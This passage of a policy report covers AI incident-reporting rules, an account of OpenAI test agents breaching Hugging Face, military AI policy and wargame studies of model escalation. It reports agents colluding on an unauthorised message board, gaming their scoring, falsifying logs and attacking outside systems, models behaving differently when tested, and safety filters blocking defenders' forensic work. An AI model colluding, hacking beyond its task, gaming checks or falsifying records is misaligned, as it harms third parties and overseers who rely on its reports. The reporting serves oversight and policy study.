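The Code's deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, not from when the harm occurred. The developer must then update its report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that sending one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers might advise it to delay reporting.

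A short deadline does not help if the law does not cover the incident. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and copies a hospital's patient records, but nobody is hurt. A signatory of the Code would have five days to report a serious breach. California requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer might therefore never have to report the hospital incident to California.

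The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident is also unclear, as the RubyGems episode showed. It includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of the terms vague or undefined.

At the federal level, the Super Intelligence Force is still designing the early-warning system that it wants developers to use.

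### One incident, day by day

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, an AI agent breaks into the control systems of a Belgian electricity company and destroys equipment. The power also fails across the border in the Netherlands, and a patient who depends on a breathing machine dies. The agent runs on a frontier model from a large Californian developer that has signed the Code. A customer had given the agent a harmless task, but the investigators don't know that.

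Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, the electricity company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The developer finds the agent in its records on Wednesday. The dates below assume that everyone reports at the deadline and that both state laws cover a death in Belgium.

| Date | Event or deadline | Who has now learned that the model was involved |
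|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Power fails | Nobody |
| 2 March | Electricity company warns the Belgian authorities | Nobody |
| 3 March | Developer identifies its model | The developer |
| 4 March | Electricity company sends its fuller notification | Nobody new |
| 5 March | The Code's two-day deadline | The AI Office |
| 6 March | New York's 72-hour deadline | New York |
| 18 March | California's 15-day deadline | California |

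By 2 March, Belgian and Dutch officials know that someone has attacked the grid in two countries, which is enough to involve EU-CyCLONe. They may reasonably suspect a hostile state. From 3 to 5 March, the developer could correct them, but no deadline requires it to yet. If it voluntarily phones Washington on 3 March, American officials will know two days before the AI Office that the attack was probably an accident. The Americans could tell Brussels immediately, but no law requires them to.

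If the agent is still active on 3 March and could kill someone else, California's 24-hour rule requires the developer to warn an appropriate authority by 4 March, a day before its European deadline. California's law allows the state to share incident reports with the federal government but does not mention foreign governments.

Britain does not appear in the table because no one has a deadline for notifying it of an incident. It would probably find out through the NCSC's contacts or from the developer, which may work with AISI. The AI Office could not simply forward the developer's report to London, because the AI Act restricts sharing confidential information with foreign authorities.

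A responsible developer would call the electricity company and the Belgian authorities on 3 March without checking these deadlines. The deadlines matter most when a company hesitates or does not know that its model caused the incident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was.

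The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. On 19 July, an alert on OpenAI's own systems led its staff to evidence that matched Hugging Face's findings. According to its technical report, OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and told the public a day later.

OpenAI thus took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its own agents. In the invented case, a nine-day delay would move the AI Office's deadline from 5 March to 12 March. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance. A monitoring tool flagged its agents' behaviour on 27 June, but staff on duty decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

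In its own investigation, Hugging Face tried to use frontier models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but their safety filters blocked requests containing the attacker's commands. The company switched to a downloadable model on its own computers. European defenders could face the same obstacle even if Washington and the developers never cut off their access, which is another reason to keep such a model ready.

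### What METR found

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two people to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days there and read or analysed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks they could not complete as intended and looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring.

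The first official account of an AI incident can be honest and still be wrong about the motive. OpenAI (2026) first said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR later concluded that they did it mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The difference matters to anyone trying to predict which other companies such agents might attack.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Investigators of an AI incident rely heavily on such records. If agents can alter them, a developer may need other evidence before it can assure a foreign government that no person ordered an attack.

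OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any important removals. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that, while drafting the report, it considered whether harsh findings might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

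METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR also suggested that narrower first investigations could establish basic facts sooner. The full report on Hugging Face appeared 36 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is fast for research but much too slow for a government deciding how to respond to an attack.

### How European authorities learned and responded

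OpenAI may have reported the break-in to the AI Office before announcing it publicly. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a page of uncertain origin, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. If the quotation is genuine, OpenAI reported the break-in about a day after identifying its agents, well within the Code's five-day limit. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for late reporting.

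The Commission's knowledge of other incidents is less clear. The public learned only in September, from outside researchers, that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the German incident. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report, or OpenAI may have sent information that did not count as a formal report.

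The dispute over the Act's exemption for pre-release testing also affects whether companies must report incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that future incidents may fall outside the rules. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the break-in probably fell outside them too. If Küsters is right, Europe got early notice only because OpenAI was willing to give it. A more secretive company could have waited for Hugging Face to solve the case.

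The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in the autumn and was still assessing their answers in early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open that month.

### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the break-in and sued it on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards.

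In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of creating a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new internal system for identifying such behaviour.

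The lawsuit may reveal internal documents that neither METR nor the AI Office has seen, and European regulators could use whatever becomes public.

### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks, messaging services and governments use cryptography to keep data secret and to check who sent it. The companies did not name the algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods.

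OpenAI and Anthropic saw no immediate threat to the public but recommended a faster switch to newer cryptography, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026). The newer standards are called "post-quantum" because they are designed to withstand future quantum computers. In a statement summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026), the companies said the weaknesses do not affect these standards.

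The US government learned of the weaknesses first. The companies say they quickly told US officials and discussed with them what to make public, according to The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026). The NSA issued a public warning on 2 December, three days before the companies explained the reason for it. American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and agreed that there was no immediate threat, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

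No public evidence shows whether the Commission, ENISA or an EU government received a similar briefing, or when. This absence only weakly suggests that none did, because governments often keep such briefings secret and the NSA could have told a French or German agency without telling Brussels. The companies also have not published the date of their first report to Washington, so outsiders cannot calculate how long any ally waited.

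None of the reporting deadlines clearly applied. The laws cover incidents in which a model does harm, escapes control or malfunctions. In this case, researchers used models to discover something dangerous, and the models apparently did what their developers wanted. A frontier developer could therefore have five days to report a break-in at one company but no deadline for reporting a weakness that affects millions of users.

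Future discoveries may reach Europe even later. Gao and Cheng (2026), in *前沿AI风险引华盛顿与硅谷同步聚焦*, cite an analyst at the investment research firm BCA Research who says that the NSA asked both companies to pause their cryptographic research after its warning. The Brussels Times instead reports that the companies continued the research after an earlier request not to expand it. The analyst also says the NSA is considering making US security clearances mandatory for the researchers. Since these normally require American citizenship, most European employees could no longer do the work, and fewer people outside the US government would be able to warn anyone.

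### Did some allies hear before others?

In December, Washington knew about the weakness before Britain did. The companies that found it are American, the NSA has the expertise to check their findings, and Britain has a very close intelligence partnership with the United States, so this does not show that the United States meant to exclude the EU. A French company that found such a weakness would probably tell Paris first.

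In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reported directly to the EU's AI Office, while Britain had no legal right to a report, so Britain does not simply rank ahead of the EU among allies. The EU seems better placed to hear about incidents that its law covers, and Britain about secrets that pass between intelligence agencies. Neither case shows that a late warning caused damage in Europe, or that differences between AI laws delayed a warning. The cryptography findings could have followed the same path even if the US, Britain and the EU had had identical rules for AI developers.

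### Keep it secret or warn everyone?

Early secrecy is easiest to justify when attackers could use a warning before defenders can. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw in days, but replacing cryptography across banks, phones and government systems takes years. By naming the weak algorithms while almost everyone still used them, the companies would have shown hostile intelligence services where to look. Confidentiality also gives investigators time to correct mistakes. OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motive had to be corrected a month later, and a wrong accusation against a foreign state would be much harder to take back.

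One argument for warning widely is that two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third could too, including one in China, and it might not tell anyone. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption, so a European ministry that starts switching encryption six months late exposes six more months of messages.

Hugging Face's response is another argument for openness. The company published what it knew before it could identify the attacker, and OpenAI soon got in touch, though OpenAI's own alert had led it to the evidence. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, later asked OpenAI for "radical transparency", including releasing details that others in the industry could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power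 for cyber defence.

The December warnings partly addressed both concerns. They advised organisations to change their cryptography without revealing to attackers how to break it. Technical details are more likely to leak if they are shared with 27 governments than with a single British agency, so it is reasonable for Washington to be selective about sharing the mathematics. But the risk of leaks is a weak reason to delay telling European governments to replace their cryptography, because that advice only works if many people follow it.

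## How do the allies govern military and intelligence uses of AI?

Each allied government decides how its own armed forces and intelligence agencies may use AI, within national law and the law of armed conflict. The EU's AI Act does not cover these uses. NATO's members have agreed on principles, but the alliance cannot enforce them. American, British, French and German policies on autonomous weapons are more similar than their wording suggests. The four governments disagree more about whether a treaty should make limits on these weapons binding.

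### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" is hard to apply because the same software can plan a supermarket's deliveries and an army's supply convoys. Recital 24 explains how to treat such cases.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
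|---|---|
| A company sells a targeting system only to armies | No |
| An army adapts a civilian product for targeting | Not to the army's use, but still to the civilian product |
| A company sells one system to both armies and police forces | Yes |
| Rescue workers borrow a military system after a flood | Yes, for the rescue work |

The EU AI Act's military exemption refers to AI systems, while the duties in Articles 53 and 55 fall on providers of models. A developer that sells the same frontier model to German businesses and the German army must therefore still give the AI Office its documents, test results and incident reports.

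The Act does not settle what happens if the developer makes a separate version with fewer safeguards and supplies it only to a defence ministry, so this more dangerous version might get less outside scrutiny than the ordinary one. The ministry could rely on another sentence of Article 2(3), which protects member states' powers over national security. The AI Office could reply that this is the same model with different post-training, and that its theft would endanger civilians too.

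### What applies instead

Under the law of armed conflict, forces must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander has these duties whether a scout or an AI model identified the target.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires governments to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Britain, France and Germany have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. Unlike an artillery shell, which works much the same way every time, an AI model may behave differently after an update or in a landscape that differs from its training data, so one review before purchase is not enough.

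National surveillance laws govern much of what intelligence agencies do with AI. In Britain, a minister and an independent judicial commissioner must both approve a warrant for intercepting communications in bulk. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the fundamental rights of foreigners abroad. American law protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects Americans, so an American agency could lawfully use a model to search foreigners' messages in cases where a German agency could not.

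### Four national policies on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The directive permits such weapons but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need. Supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles are exempt from these reviews, since nobody could approve each shot in time.

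In October 2024, Biden issued a national security framework that banned certain uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Three months later, Trump ordered a review of the policies based on Biden's main AI order, which left the framework's future uncertain.

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion. This left the directive on autonomous weapons unchanged, but the directive is internal policy, so Hegseth can relax it without asking Congress. If he did, a supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" would have no contractual ground to object.

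Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A 2024 directive turned the defence ministry's ethical principles into detailed requirements for the people who buy and run AI systems. France has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partly autonomous ones if a commander sets their limits. Germany rejects lethal weapons that operate entirely outside human control. In 2022, France, Germany and five other European countries proposed at the UN that states outlaw fully autonomous weapons and regulate other autonomous weapons.

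If an officer sent a drone to a defined area of open country for one hour, programmed to destroy any enemy tank it recognised, all four governments could probably permit it. An American lawyer could say that the officer had used appropriate judgment, and a French lawyer could say that the officer had set the target, place and time. The policies would differ more over a drone that chose its own area or kinds of target, which France rules out but the American directive does not.

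### NATO's principles and the Maven Smart System

NATO adopted its AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. It lists six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means that people can notice when a system behaves in unintended ways and switch it off. Five of the six closely follow principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, so the alliance's stated approach largely matches the American one.

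The principles took on more practical importance in March 2025, when NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. NATO's version combines information from many sources to help staff at Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations, find targets and plan. NATO completed the purchase only six months after setting out what it needed.

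A shared tool like this needs common data. If a vehicle has one label in Polish drone video and another in American satellite images, the software may count it twice. Each country also decides which intelligence it will share and with whom, so two officers in the same headquarters may see different maps.

It needs common testing too, because a small error rate can produce many false alarms. For example, software might find 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flag only 1% of other vehicles. In an area with 20 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles, it would flag 19 launchers and 100 harmless vehicles, so only 16% of its alerts would be correct. That share would change in snow or with another country's cameras. NATO's revised strategy calls for a testing network across the alliance, which also has a Data and AI Review Board to turn the principles into standards.

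Finally, allies must agree on what the human reviewing an AI system's alerts has to do. An officer who approves all 119 alerts without checking them satisfies a rule that a human must decide, but spares none of the harmless vehicles. The officer needs enough time, a second source of evidence and the authority to reject an alert. Neither NATO's principles nor the American and British phrases about human judgment specify how much of each. The omission matters because one government may let its officers strike on evidence that another would consider too thin.

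Maven also ties NATO to American suppliers. France is replacing Palantir's software in its domestic intelligence agency, but French officers at NATO headquarters may still have to work with Maven. In its announcement, NATO said that the system used large language models, but it did not name their developers. Their identity became more relevant in 2026, when the Pentagon ordered one developer's models removed from its own systems.

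### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth's January instruction conflicted with both prohibitions.

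On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. (Just Security dates the designation to February.)

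The Pentagon has a reasonable case for wanting control. Officers should not have to ask a company's permission in the middle of an operation, and voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a government. Amodei replied that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI could do with data the government can buy. Both sides could be right and still be unable to agree on a contract. The Pentagon went further than the usual solution of finding another supplier, and the courts have disagreed about whether it had the authority to do so.

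Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one of them down, calling it "illegal and baseless" and "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order also blocked wider measures that told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors to stop even unrelated business with it. The Pentagon remained free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

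On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by that law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026)).

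By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks it will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

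### What the dispute means for allied governments

European defence companies that sell to the Pentagon have the most immediate problem. A British or Italian manufacturer may use Claude to write software for its own government but has to keep it out of work for the Pentagon. When the same engineers write code for both on a joint project, the simplest solution is to stop using Claude altogether. An American purchasing decision would then change which tools a European ministry's suppliers use.

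The disputed contract terms would also have protected Europeans less than Americans, because the ban on autonomous warfare applied regardless of the target, while the ban on surveillance covered only Americans. Neither Anthropic's condition nor the "any lawful use" rule would necessarily prevent the Pentagon from using a model to analyse the communications of millions of Germans. European governments that want a limit on such surveillance would have to negotiate it with Washington.

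A Pentagon ban on a model could also disrupt NATO systems that rely on it. American staff might have to stop using part of the alliance's software, or NATO might have to replace the model and repeat its tests. No such case has been reported, but a 180-day removal order leaves little time for 32 countries to agree on a substitute. Calcara and Meyers find that both the Biden and Trump administrations consulted allies only to a limited extent on security policy for AI.

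Allies can reduce the risk by insisting that shared software works with models from several developers. France can also buy from a French company. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, which the French military can run on French computers. This removes the dependence on Washington, but a European supplier could also refuse certain uses, so it doesn't settle who decides what a model may do.

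### Which governments signed the international texts

In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of meetings on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. At the first one, in The Hague, the United States launched its own non-binding Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy. Governments that endorse the final version of November 2023 promise, among other things, to have lawyers review weapons, test systems throughout their use, have senior officials oversee the riskiest ones, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 governments had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not.

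| Text | US | UK | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statement calling for negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, October 2026 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

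The split between Washington and the Europeans opened in Trump's second term. The United States voted for a UN resolution on the risks and benefits of military AI in 2024, but in November 2025 it voted against a similar one in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it, while 166 countries voted in favour. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime". The resolution asked governments to study the subject and authorised a three-day meeting, so the United States was objecting to what it might lead to. The United States also opposed a second resolution, on AI in nuclear command.

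At A Coruña, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration. The United States and China both declined, as China had in Seoul. The declaration was voluntary, and much of it resembled what the Pentagon already required of itself, so the American refusal is probably better evidence of Washington's dislike of international AI governance than of how American forces will behave.

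### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have joined. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. They have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted them to agree on binding rules by the end of 2026.

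A large majority of states supports some kind of action on autonomous weapons. In 2023, 164 states voted in committee for a UN resolution on the subject. The United Nations lists five opponents and eight abstainers, and the United States is in neither group. A similar resolution won 156 votes in 2025, and the latest figure is 163, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. These numbers overstate support for a treaty, because the resolutions are mild. The 2025 text called only for work on the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

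On 22 October 2026, 50 countries led by Ireland demanded that an expert group negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol on autonomous weapons that year. France, Germany and Italy signed, but Britain did not, having long argued that existing law is enough. The United States preferred to leave controls to each country (Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026)).

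The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the last night. The treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. Under the draft at about two in the morning, governments would still "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports the same outcome.

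The expert group now has until 2028 to write a text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

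Accounts differ on whether European allies opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a very short summary of a Guardian article, lists Britain, France and Germany with the United States as countries that resisted being bound. This fits Britain's record, but France and Germany had publicly asked for negotiations a month earlier. That request is better evidence of their position, though they could want negotiations and still resist particular limits on their own weapons. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) names only the United States, Russia and Israel as examples of large arms producers opposed to binding rules.

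Løvold wants willing governments to write a treaty elsewhere, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Britain, France and Germany joined both treaties, while the United States and Russia joined neither. The cluster munitions treaty explicitly lets its members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons, so NATO can operate when its members have different legal duties. That would be harder with AI, because a cluster bomb belongs to one country's air force, while allied officers may all rely on the same targeting software.

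## Could AI and divided allies make an international crisis more dangerous?

AI could make an international crisis more dangerous by leaving leaders less time to decide, giving them advice they trust too much, or making a government fear that it is about to lose its weapons. The evidence so far is mostly theory and simulation. Disagreements between the United States and Europe could add to the danger, but there is no public case of this. Differences between their civil AI laws are among the less likely causes.

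### How AI could push leaders to escalate

Escalation is a move to a more intense or wider conflict, such as answering a cyberattack with an air strike. Leaders can avoid it more easily when they have time. In 1962, Kennedy spent six days discussing the Soviet missiles in Cuba with his advisers before he announced a naval blockade. If AI lets one side find targets and plan a strike in minutes, the other side may feel it has to respond before it has checked the warning or contacted anyone. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites the scholar James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that nuclear stability depends on.

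AI can also save time. If a missile would take 30 minutes to arrive and software cuts the analysis of the warning from 15 minutes to five, the president has ten more minutes to think. The benefit disappears if the president strikes sooner instead, which is tempting for anyone who expects the enemy to do the same.

Officials may trust an AI system too much even when they formally make every decision. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) warns that they could come to follow a model's advice with little thought, which would effectively leave the model in charge. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An officer who had seen such a system give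 good advice for years might have found it harder to doubt.

The fear of losing one's weapons directly threatens crisis stability. A government that believes an AI-aided cyberattack could cut its commanders off from their missiles might use them while it still can, even if the belief is wrong. Its rival would struggle to dispel the belief, because a state with such an ability would also deny having it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a security policy centre in Geneva, includes the probing of nuclear command systems among the dangers that worry all the major powers. It notes that hostile states already use frontier models to automate cyberattacks but gives no example of an attack on a nuclear command system.

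### Early experiments with models at war

The first experiments on how language models behave in simulated conflicts used models that are now very old. Rivera and colleagues had a single model play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. They tested five models in three scenarios, running ten games for each combination.

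In what Rivera and colleagues call a proof-of-concept study, all five models escalated at the start. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in the scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but in the same scenario GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for ten and GPT-4o for nine.

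The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless shot at, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon choose targets. The models were poor at imitating particular people. Their choices did not change significantly even when Lamparth and colleagues described the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". An intelligence agency that used such a model to predict how a particular foreign leader would react might learn very little.

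### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. They had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

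At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The only exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. A defence ministry that tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would therefore have thought it much more cautious than it was under time pressure. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot completely separate the effects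 of the two.

### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions instead of long games. Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI asked eight American and Chinese models 9,514 questions five times each. The questions covered crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

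In the crisis questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. When asked each question five times, models gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the questions. For 24%, they chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others.

The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines, which a good adviser would take into account.

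### Why these games are weak evidence about governments

The results depend heavily on the rules of the game. In Payne's simulation, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". Under those conditions, a model could escalate simply because doing so helped it win. In Payne's earlier *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), which used different scenarios, models escalated once in more than 700 decisions.

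The headline numbers are also hard to compare. Payne's 95% is a share of whole games, while the 2% from Jensen and colleagues is a share of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, counting both sides. If a model chose nuclear use 2% of the time and each choice were independent, almost half of games that long would still include nuclear use.

Models may also answer differently because they recognise that they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) examines this possibility for questions about war. The language a model reasons in can also affect its answers. Jensen and colleagues report a finding from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

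No government is known to let a language model decide whether to go to war. A president, unlike a model, has generals, diplomats and allies who can object, and would have to live with the consequences of a war. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison, so nobody knows how often people would have chosen nuclear threats in the same situations.

The experiments offer decent evidence about the quality of a model's advice. An official who asks a model what to do in a crisis may get a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, then ask again and get a recommendation for restraint. Officials therefore have good reason not to rely on one answer, whatever the model's developer says about its safety.

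### Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

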